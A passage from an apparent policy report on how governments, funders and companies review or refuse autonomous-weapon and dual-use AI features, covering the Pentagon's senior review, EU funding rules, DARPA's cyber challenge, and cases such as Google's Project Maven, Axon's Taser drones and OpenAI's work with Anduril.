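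At the first review, officials must verify that the design allows people to exercise enough judgement over the use of force. They also check that the drone will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. This drone can't request instructions when its radio is jammed, so it must be able to stop by itself. The design must account for risks to anything that isn't a target, and must limit failures and tampering. The Army also needs realistic test plans, a plan for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

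The risk to bystanders would probably cause the most trouble, since a launcher may look like a lorry carrying pipes from the air. The officials could ask for a smaller search area or a shorter flight. They could also ask the company to train the detector on more pictures of launchers and lorries, which would make the drone both safer and more effective as a weapon. If the company had left military vehicles out of the training data, the reviewers would see an unreliable detector, and the obvious remedy would be to add those vehicles.

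Before fielding, the officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must cover realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool the drone, and show that the Army can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must understand the controls and the system's limits, someone must be watching for changes that could cause failures, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

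The requirement for quick reprogramming is sensible, because a drone that mistakenly attacks lorries should not take a year to fix, but it conflicts with removing a capability permanently. If engineers can quickly retrain a detector to ignore lorries, they can probably also quickly retrain it to recognise new objects, including any its developer left out.

The Army needs two new approvals if it later wants the drone to attack artillery or soldiers and these differ "substantially" from the targets already approved. Large changes in the algorithms, the mission or the setting also require both approvals. The service that owns the drone first judges whether a change is large enough. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to.

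In a war, the Army may not have to wait for the senior review. Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes and criticises the lack of transparency. The waiver's wording doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but a waiver would remove the only stage at which officials outside the Army have to agree.

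### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the people who command and operate it. Neither version defines the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association made the same observation about the 2023 text.

The US government has defended the phrase as deliberately flexible, and the argument has some merit. A commander who studies a valley for two days, finds no civilians and sends in an autonomous drone for 20 minutes may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves 60 targets in an hour. A rule that a person must approve each strike would forbid what the commander did and allow what the operator did. CSIS reports that Michael Horowitz told an interviewer the directive's approach was sound before he oversaw its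 2023 revision at the Pentagon.

The drawback is that outsiders can hardly show that a reviewer misapplied the standard, and officials can relax it without changing its wording. The department's thinking seems to be changing. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, though it may be true of current practice.

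The published terms of OpenAI's contract forbid its model to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgement, which a commander can exercise before launch. If the directive is the only applicable policy, the terms seem to allow the model to direct an autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review.

A language model that runs in a data centre and draws up a list of targets might not count as part of a weapon system. If it does count but an officer selects targets from the list, the weapon is probably semi-autonomous. In either case, the senior officials would not review the model.

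### The ordered rewrite and the Senate's text

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring. The deadline fell in early September, and it is not publicly known whether the department met it, so the rules may already have changed. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

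Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry. In a June letter (Gallego, 2026), he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He worried that adversaries might trick hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that other countries might then restrict US bases or flights. These arguments concern military effectiveness, so they may carry more weight inside the Pentagon than an appeal to ethics.

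The department has meanwhile put pressure on reviewers of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work.

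Some of this is reasonable. One service can no longer repeat another's safety review without a material change, and a unit under drone attack can't wait months for paperwork. But according to the summary, only a rejection needs a signed explanation, so a lawyer with doubts on the ninth day would find it easier to approve.

Congress could make the senior review harder to weaken by putting it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the annual defence authorization act, finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the text would codify the existing review and say more about what human judgement involves. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic. The text would also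 create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow autonomous weapons down. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, although the department had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the committee's text and the cut, the office would have to meet a legal standard with a third of its previous budget.

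The text had not become law by early December 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the full Senate failed to open debate on its bill in a 50–46 vote in July and had not taken it up again by 17 November. The House passed its own version, and committee staff began negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the chair of the House committee had raised doubts about a new command for autonomous warfare, but that is a different proposal, so we can't infer from his doubts what the negotiators will do with the review.

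Both bills expire if Congress passes no final act before 3 January 2027. The proposal might still return, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee, which largely copied the bill he introduced with Senator Chris Coons.

### European research money

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, may fund only work that focuses exclusively on civil applications. Eligibility is decided before a project starts and depends on its purpose, so a technology with obvious military uses can still qualify. A team could win a grant for a rescue drone, complete it as promised and later license the software to an arms company.

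Every applicant fills in an ethics self-assessment, which includes questions about AI. The European Commission then screens the proposals it wants to fund, with help from independent experts, and sends serious cases for a fuller assessment. The experts see the research plan and can recommend requirements, which become part of the grant agreement. The Commission can refuse an ethically unacceptable project or end it later. The applicant receives the experts' report, which is not normally made public.

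These reviewers review projects early enough to change what a developer builds. They could ask the drone team to drop the tracker, store images for only a day or appoint an outside adviser. But their authority ends with the grant, and they see only the use the applicant describes, so they may find nothing to object to if the team doesn't foresee a military buyer.

The European Defence Fund pays for military work, but its regulation bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that give people no possibility of meaningful control over selection and engagement decisions "when carrying out strikes against humans". It makes an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The Commission also screens these projects for ethical problems with independent experts.

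The exclusion goes further than the US directive, which allows officials to approve any lawful autonomous weapon. But it might not cover the drone that hunts launchers. The Army in the example wants to destroy a vehicle that may have four people inside. An applicant could call this a strike on an object, while a critic would call it a strike on humans. Even for strikes on humans, the regulation requires only the possibility of control, so a stop button might satisfy it if the operator can use it in time.

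The civil-only rule may not last beyond 2027. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper on supporting dual-use research, and one of its options was to drop the exclusive civil focus in parts of the next programme. The Commission's 2025 proposal for that programme would allow dual-use work, but the European Parliament and the member governments both have to agree to it.

Supporters of admitting dual-use work argue that the present separation wastes money, since armies and civilian services increasingly need the same technology. The change might also improve the review, because applicants would have less reason to hide a military customer. But scientists who joined a civil project would lose their only firm assurance about its purpose. The ethics experts would also need to know much more about weapons, and some of the relevant facts might be secret.

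### DARPA's advisers and the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, brings in specialists on ethical, legal and social questions. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, was its first visiting scholar in the field. These advisers can work with a programme manager while the goals can still change, well before a weapon would reach the senior review. They might ask who will be blamed for an error, or whether a product makes sense outside the laboratory.

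DARPA's advisers can only make recommendations. The programme manager and the agency's leaders decide whether to act on them, and the public rarely sees them. The outside experts who helped with Evo 2 had a similar role, but DARPA's advisers deal with the funder and can therefore influence what several developers are asked to build.

In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA chose to spread a dual-use capability. Between 2023 and 2025, teams competed to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on. In the final round, in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. The rules required finalists to publish their systems as open source, and four did so immediately.

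An attacker can use the same software to look for flaws without repairing them. DARPA's announcement of the results describes no misuse review before the release, though there may have been an internal one. DARPA had promised publication in the rules from the start, before anybody knew how well the systems would work, so by August 2025 a reviewer who wanted to withhold a system would have had to break that promise to the teams.

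The decision is still easy to defend. Volunteers maintain much of the software at risk and could not pay for a commercial tool or pass a long vetting process. The teams also published only their code, not the commercial large language models it relied on. Anyone who downloads the code still needs a model to run it, so a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI can block some misuse through its safeguards. That protection weakens as openly available models improve.

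The case for a review is stronger now than it was then. Anthropic limits the full cyber skills of its Mythos models to vetted users, which suggests that a similar contest today could produce something much more dangerous. DARPA could keep a rule in favour of publication but let an independent panel delay a release for, say, 90 days while maintainers repair the flaws a system has found. It would have to write this into the rules before the contest so that teams know what they are agreeing to.

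### British and German reviewers

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its defence ministry carries out Article 36 reviews. The ministry added ethical principles for AI in 2022 and more detailed internal rules (JSP 936) in 2024. These rules cover all AI in defence, including logistics and office software, and require teams to assess ethical risks and name people responsible for them. The ministry also consults an outside ethics panel, which advises on policy but cannot veto a project. The ministry says weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable, but this phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one.

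Germany relies more on the researchers themselves. Since 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, have encouraged universities and institutes to set up committees for security-relevant research. Scientists who fear their work could be misused can ask the local committee for advice, and colleagues may also raise concerns. The members, mostly academics from several fields, may suggest a different method or limited publication. They generally advise rather than forbid, because the constitution protects freedom of research.

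The team behind the rescue drone could usefully ask such a committee about the tracker before writing it. But a team that sees no problem, or doesn't want to hear about one, can choose not to consult the committee. Some German universities go further with "civil clauses", which commit them to peaceful research, though somebody still has to decide what counts as peaceful.

### Whether review changes projects

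There is very little evidence that any of these reviews makes developers leave features out. The only public figure for the US senior review comes from 2019, seven years after the first directive, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers.

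A third possibility is that the review works by deterrence. A programme manager who wants to avoid two rounds of approval by very senior officials can keep an operator in charge of selecting targets. The review would then have changed the design of many weapons without examining any of them. That would be a success for human control only if the operators make real decisions rather than approving whatever the software suggests. The figure of zero is consistent with all three explanations, and it is too old to be evidence about the weapons of 2026.

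There are no public figures on how many weapons the senior officials have since approved, altered or refused, and no comparable figures for DARPA's advisers or Britain's ethical risk assessments. States that carry out Article 36 reviews seldom disclose even how many they have done. In Germany, the research foundation and the academy run a joint committee that reports from time to time on the local committees' work. Its reports may be the best place for a researcher to start looking for case counts.

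Even accurate counts of refusals would understate the effect of a review. The Pentagon's working group can advise on problems before a service asks for approval. A sensible service would fix them first, and the official record would then show only that the weapon was submitted and approved. Counts of changes could overstate the effect, because many of the requirements that European ethics experts impose concern consent forms or the storage of personal data and don't alter a system's capabilities.

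The US government may already hold much of the missing information on its own reviews. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence department to report to Congress each year, until the end of 2029, on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A public version could omit the weapons' names and state how many the services submitted, found exempt, withdrew, or fielded under a waiver, and how many officials approved unchanged, approved with changes, or refused. One sentence on each change would show whether reviewers had removed a function, restricted it, or only asked for more tests.

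Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons should produce another useful record, because it requires a signed explanation for every rejection. If the task force published a summary of these explanations, outsiders could see for the first time why military reviewers say no. They would still need a sample of the approvals to judge whether the 10-day target had led lawyers to miss anything.

The European Commission could settle the question for its own programmes with little extra work. Its experts already record their requirements for each project. They could also record whether each requirement changed what the system would be able to do, and the Commission could publish the totals. Researchers could then compare the original proposals with the finished systems. They would need to check again a few years later, because dropped features sometimes return after the grant ends.

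## What followed when companies dropped or kept weapon-relevant features

Some companies publicly give up military or police features, and reporters tend to check on them later, so these decisions are easier to follow than government reviewers' decisions. Google, the police supplier Axon, a group of robot makers and OpenAI all set public limits on weapon-related work between 2018 and 2024. Enough time has passed to see how long the limits lasted and whether anyone else supplied what these companies ruled out.

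### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, on an 18-month contract. Google's software was meant to pick out objects in the footage for analysts, much as the rescue company's software picks out people in photographs. Castelino notes in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) that the same capability could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

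Google's managers decided to leave Project Maven under pressure from staff, apparently without any involvement from outside reviewers. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven". But The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on it until the contract ended in March 2019. The Pentagon therefore got everything Google had promised and had nine months to find a replacement.

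The programme continued with other contractors. Palantir became the best known of them. In 2024 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage with other intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

Within a week of Greene's announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles listing applications the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the entry on weapons, which covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". This restriction was narrower than the protesters wanted. Google could argue that the principal purpose of software like Maven's is to sort footage, even if an officer later uses the results to plan a strike. Google also had not promised to stay out of other military AI projects.

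Google removed the list in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it. The company replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025), which does not rule out any product.

By 2026 Google was a major military supplier. Its Gemini models powered GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, when it opened in December 2025. The portal had 80,000 daily users at launch and 1.5 million by June, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

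In late April Google also signed a contract for classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes terms that allow use for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, reads "should not" as a preference that the Pentagon could ignore without breaching the contract. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own.

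Google kept the contract despite employee protests and departures. More than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter of protest on the day Google signed, and it later had about 1,000 signatures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the departure of two researchers in October.

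Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave *Fortune* some reasons for the different outcome (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*; the reporter shares her surname). She said that layoffs have weakened tech workers' bargaining position and that, after Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

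Google's managers also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. In 2018 they could let a contract lapse and expect to win others, but by April 2026 they had seen the government exclude Anthropic for refusing similar terms. All of these changes made it easier for Google to go ahead, so it is hard to know how much each one mattered.

### Axon's face recognition and Taser drones

Axon makes the Taser and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could advise the company but not veto a product.

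Axon's ethics board first considered face recognition, which would let an officer's camera compare the people it films with a list of suspects. After a year of work, the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders, according to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon agreed in June 2019 to leave it out. The chief executive, Rick Smith, said Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", according to Complex. The board had said it would reconsider if the technology became more accurate and fair.

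Axon continued to research face recognition in the laboratory, so it was withholding the feature rather than removing it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with face recognition, worn by about 50 officers. The software compared faces with two watch lists totalling about 7,000 people. Trained staff reviewed any matches later, and the officers wearing the cameras did not learn of them. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identifies Corsight AI as the supplier of the recognition software and reports that a fault had stopped the matching for a week.

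The Edmonton trial had less outside review than the original decision. The local police commission looked at the plan in September 2025 and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Her office warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. As of April 2026, the police had not published their findings.

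Axon can reasonably say that it did not break its word, because it had declined to sell face recognition partly over accuracy concerns, and Smith says accuracy has improved significantly. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the old board, wants Axon to publish the tests behind that claim. He also told the Associated Press that neither police agencies nor their suppliers should make this decision alone.

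Axon's second product was a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the proposal, called Project ION. Friedman told The Record that members quickly ruled out using the drone on protesters or to patrol a border. That left a small pilot study in which police would use it only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against even this, and began writing a report on the safeguards Axon would need if it went ahead anyway.

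On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Police would remotely operate drones stationed in schools and other public places, with cameras and sensors to help detect an attack. Axon's AI ethics board had never considered this use, and nine of its 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem and that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project the same day.

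The resignations and four days of bad publicity stopped Axon, at least temporarily, after the board's vote had failed to. The company then replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). It kept researching Taser drones and in July 2023 bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can already carry a loud device to distract people. By September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale.

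Drones have since become a large part of Axon's business. In November 2026, Axon announced a further investment of $1.2 billion in Skydio, whose drones it will sell to police forces in the United States and Canada. Axon presents them as a way to see what is happening before officers arrive. They give Axon a much larger fleet that it could arm later, although many police forces would probably have bought camera drones even if no one had proposed adding a Taser.

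### The robot makers' pledge

Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter in October 2022 about their robots that can walk or drive over difficult ground. The six companies promised not to weaponise these "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to help anyone else do so (Fortune, 2022). They made this decision themselves and named no outside body to check that they kept to it.

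Other people had already attached weapons to some of the signatories' robots and posted videos of them, according to The Robot Report. Robert Playter, the head of Boston Dynamics, told Axios he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). He was also thinking of sales, since the public will not accept walking robots it does not trust.

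The pledge is narrower than its title, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, suggests. The signatories accepted existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law (Liarokapis, 2022, *Not Weaponizing Robots*). Boston Dynamics also continued to support police and safety work, such as inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs (Robotics and Automation News, 2022). A signatory might be able to build a robot as a weapon from the start without breaking the pledge, because such a robot would arguably not be "general-purpose".

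Robot makers are also unlikely to be able to remove the disputed capability, because a robot that can carry a gas detector up a flight of stairs can carry a rifle of the same weight. The gun needs little more than a bracket and a remote trigger. The manufacturer can refuse to sell to a customer who plans to arm the robot, or stop repairing and updating the robot once it is armed, but neither would disarm a robot that already works.

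Armies could still get armed robots from companies other than Boston Dynamics and its fellow signatories. In October 2021, a year before the pledge, Ghost Robotics had displayed a four-legged robot carrying another company's rifle at a US Army trade show. Michigan Tech (2022) contrasts the pledge with a Chinese company's robot dog, which carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone. The pledge may have made arming a robot harder for individuals, who are more likely to depend on a manufacturer's ordinary sales and support, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

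### OpenAI, Anduril and a "defensive only" limit

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed that ban but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm others. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company, to improve systems that protect troops from drones. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* describes this as a partial reversal, in which OpenAI decided that defensive systems were acceptable. Some OpenAI staff raised concerns, but there is no public sign that anyone outside the two companies reviewed the decision.

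The public announcement by OpenAI and Anduril did not limit the companies to defence against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they called anti-drone systems an "initial focus". The version of the announcement in Defence Leaders' *Anduril Partners With OpenAI To Boost AI Capabilities Of US Military* also lists "legacy manned platforms", presumably ordinary crewed aircraft, among the aerial threats. The companies may have written a tighter limit into their contract, but they have not published one.

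OpenAI could have defined "defensive" by what the system may fire at, by when or where it may fire, or by what it contributes. Each would allow or forbid something its author probably did not intend to.

| Possible limit | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Only aircraft without a crew | Allows an attack on a drone that is only filming, and forbids stopping a piloted bomber |
| Only objects that have begun to attack | May leave too little time to respond, while "about to attack" depends on someone's judgement |
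| Only near the user's own troops or bases | Protects troops who are invading another country |
| Only detection and assessment, not firing | Allows the system to send a person's position to an artillery battery |

Combining them works better. A contract could allow the system to direct fire only at uncrewed aircraft flying towards a listed base and within five kilometres of it, and forbid the system to report the position of any person or vehicle on the ground. An inspector could check nearly all of these terms against the system's records. The limit on directing fire resembles the Pentagon's exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend a base against objects.

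An army would probably resist the ban on reporting positions. A system that tracks an incoming drone can often also locate its pilot, and soldiers at the base will see attacking him as self-defence as long as he is free to launch another drone. But reporting his position would turn a system for shooting down machines into one for finding people to kill. If a company objects to that, it has to say so in the contract, because the word "defensive" will not rule it out.

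Even a precise limit covers only what the system itself does. A base that is safe from drones can launch its own attacks with less risk, and no contract term about aircraft can prevent that. OpenAI's partnership with Anduril involved training OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Quartz. A model that learns to combine sensor readings and rank threats could also help rank targets for an attack. To keep a system defensive, a developer would have to control both who has the model and what terms they agree to.

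OpenAI's military work did not stay within this limit. In February 2026, less than 15 months after announcing its partnership with Anduril, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with the exceptions it has published. That agreement is a separate contract, so the Anduril partnership may still concentrate on drones. But a customer or employee who took "defensive only" to describe all of OpenAI's military work would have been wrong by then.

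### Whether refusal is pointless if someone else will supply the feature

Google refused to continue with Maven, and the Pentagon got its image analysis anyway. People who think refusal is pointless can cite this case to argue that by walking away, a company loses revenue and influence and achieves nothing. Nolan points out in *Fortune* that Google could use this argument in its own defence by 2026, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

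If three suppliers all reason this way, they will all supply a feature that none of them wants to exist, and each will have predicted the other two correctly. The argument is a prediction about other companies, so a supplier who makes it needs evidence of how likely those companies are to agree, how soon they could deliver and how good their product would be.

An invented calculation shows how much these things matter. Suppose a ministry wants the rescue company's tracker for a weapon and would use it for 60 months. Each month of use does one unit of harm, so if the company agrees, the total is 60 units. If the company refuses, the expected harm is

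p × q × (60 − d),

where p is the probability that another supplier provides a tracker, d is the delay in months, and q is the harm the substitute does each month compared with the original.

| Situation after a refusal | p | d | q | Expected harm | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival almost certainly supplies an equal tracker soon | 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 54 | 6 |
| The rival needs much longer | 0.95 | 18 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
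| The rival needs much longer and may refuse too | 0.6 | 18 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| The rival is quick, but its tracker is less useful to an attacker | 0.95 | 3 | 0.8 | 43 | 17 |
| The rival is quick, but its tracker hits more bystanders | 0.95 | 3 | 1.2 | 65 | −5 |

In the first row, refusing prevents only a tenth of the harm. A longer delay raises this to a third, even though the ministry is just as likely to get its tracker in the end. The last row shows that a worse product from a less careful company can do more harm than the refused one would have done. This risk is especially relevant to a developer who believes, as Amodei does, that its own knowledge of the model makes the model safer.

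A refusal can also change how other companies behave. Suppose three other firms could build the tracker, and each independently has a 60% chance of agreeing. The probability that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the first company's refusal halves each firm's chance to 30%, that probability falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With a delay of three months and a tracker of equal quality, the refusal then prevents about 23 units of harm instead of 7. But if ten firms could build the tracker, the probability would still be about 97% even at 30% each, so a norm against supplying something is most useful when few companies can make it.

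Real companies do not decide independently. If a government punishes the first company to refuse, the others may become more willing to comply, so a refusal can also increase p.

The calculation omits a feature's benefits, which a refusal can also delay or prevent. If the tracker would mainly protect a base from drones, people might die because of an 18-month delay. The calculation also omits differences in contract terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told *Fortune* that Google's agreement looks "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. When a developer with firm limits leaves, the buyer may turn to one with weaker limits.

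### What replaced the refused features

Maven is the best example of full replacement, since the programme continued and grew after Google left. But no public source compares the Pentagon's image analysis in a later year, such as 2020, with what Google might have delivered. The handover may have delayed the Pentagon by a year or not at all. Google gave nine months' notice, which would have kept any gap short.

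Language model suppliers now seem even easier to replace. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon wants several suppliers. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (Android Authority, *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026). When one supplier leaves a portal with three similar models, its users can switch to another the same day. Replacement is slower when people have built their work around a particular model, which is presumably why the government allowed up to six months to phase out Claude.

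Ordinary services such as file storage are even easier to replace, because many companies offer them. The Israeli intelligence unit that lost some of its access to Microsoft's cloud appears to have moved its recordings before Microsoft acted.

Axon's face recognition is the best evidence that withholding a feature can delay its use. Six and a half years passed between Axon's promise to keep the feature off its body cameras and the Edmonton trial. Because Axon has a large share of the market, its decision mattered more than a small company's would have. But the decision was not the only cause of the delay. The technology was less accurate in 2019, several US states and dozens of cities restricted its use by police, and other large technology companies also paused their sales. Axon's refusal kept face recognition off most American body cameras, but police could still use it on other equipment,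 as British police did when they tested live face recognition on London's streets.

The substitute for the Taser drone came late and works differently. Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, sells drones that confront an attacker inside a school. They were due to be operating in three Florida schools by the end of March 2026, almost four years after Axon's pause (Hartman, *Photos*, *Texas Tribune*, 2026). People pilot the drones, which can fly into an attacker or spray pepper gel, and the company's chief executive says that AI does not operate them (*Drones to fight school shooters?*, Geo News, 2026). The drones carry no Taser, and the system relies on a teacher raising the alarm by phone instead of on constant surveillance.

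That last difference matters because the members who resigned objected as much to the surveillance as to the weapon. If the dispute over Axon's plan led the new company to avoid AI and automatic detection, then the refusal led to a better substitute. But the new company's chief executive got the idea from the war in Ukraine, and he may have chosen human pilots simply because they fly better indoors. Neither published account covers whether he considered Axon's experience.

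The clearest case of a lower-quality substitute would be an armed robot that works less well because its maker could not use a Boston Dynamics machine. Boston Dynamics was among the most advanced robot makers in 2022, so this is plausible, but no published test compares its robots with armed ones from other makers. An army may also care more about a robot's price and gun than about how well it climbs stairs.

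Some evidence suggests that refusals change norms, though the changes have not lasted well. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, told the Associated Press that it could add face recognition but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so later, and it may have been responding to the same public criticism as Axon rather than to Axon's decision. Still, it did not immediately adopt the feature Axon had declined. The robot makers persuaded five competitors, but not Ghost Robotics, to sign a common promise.

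Google's principles did not stop its rivals from taking military work, and Google eventually abandoned them. While they lasted, they gave employees a public text to hold the company to. More than 900 Google employees later called on the company to support Anthropic's red lines, so some staff still supported refusing after the company had given up the idea. The contract that Google signed two months later did not reflect that view.

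The most useful missing evidence is when, for each refusal, the buyer first asked for the feature, when another supplier delivered it, and when the substitute performed as well as the refused version would have. Purchasing offices have many of these dates. They could also record how many companies they approached and why each one declined, which would give a real figure for p. Without such records, outsiders know who eventually supplied a feature but not how long the buyer had to wait or what compromises it had to make.

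Public cases are also an unreliable sample. When a company declines to add a feature and the customer drops the idea, the company makes no announcement and reporters don't cover it. Refusals mostly become public when the customer wants the feature badly enough to argue or find another supplier, so the known cases probably make replacement look more common than it is. Interviews with engineers and purchasing officials, who could speak without naming the customer, might show how many requests were dropped after the first refusal.
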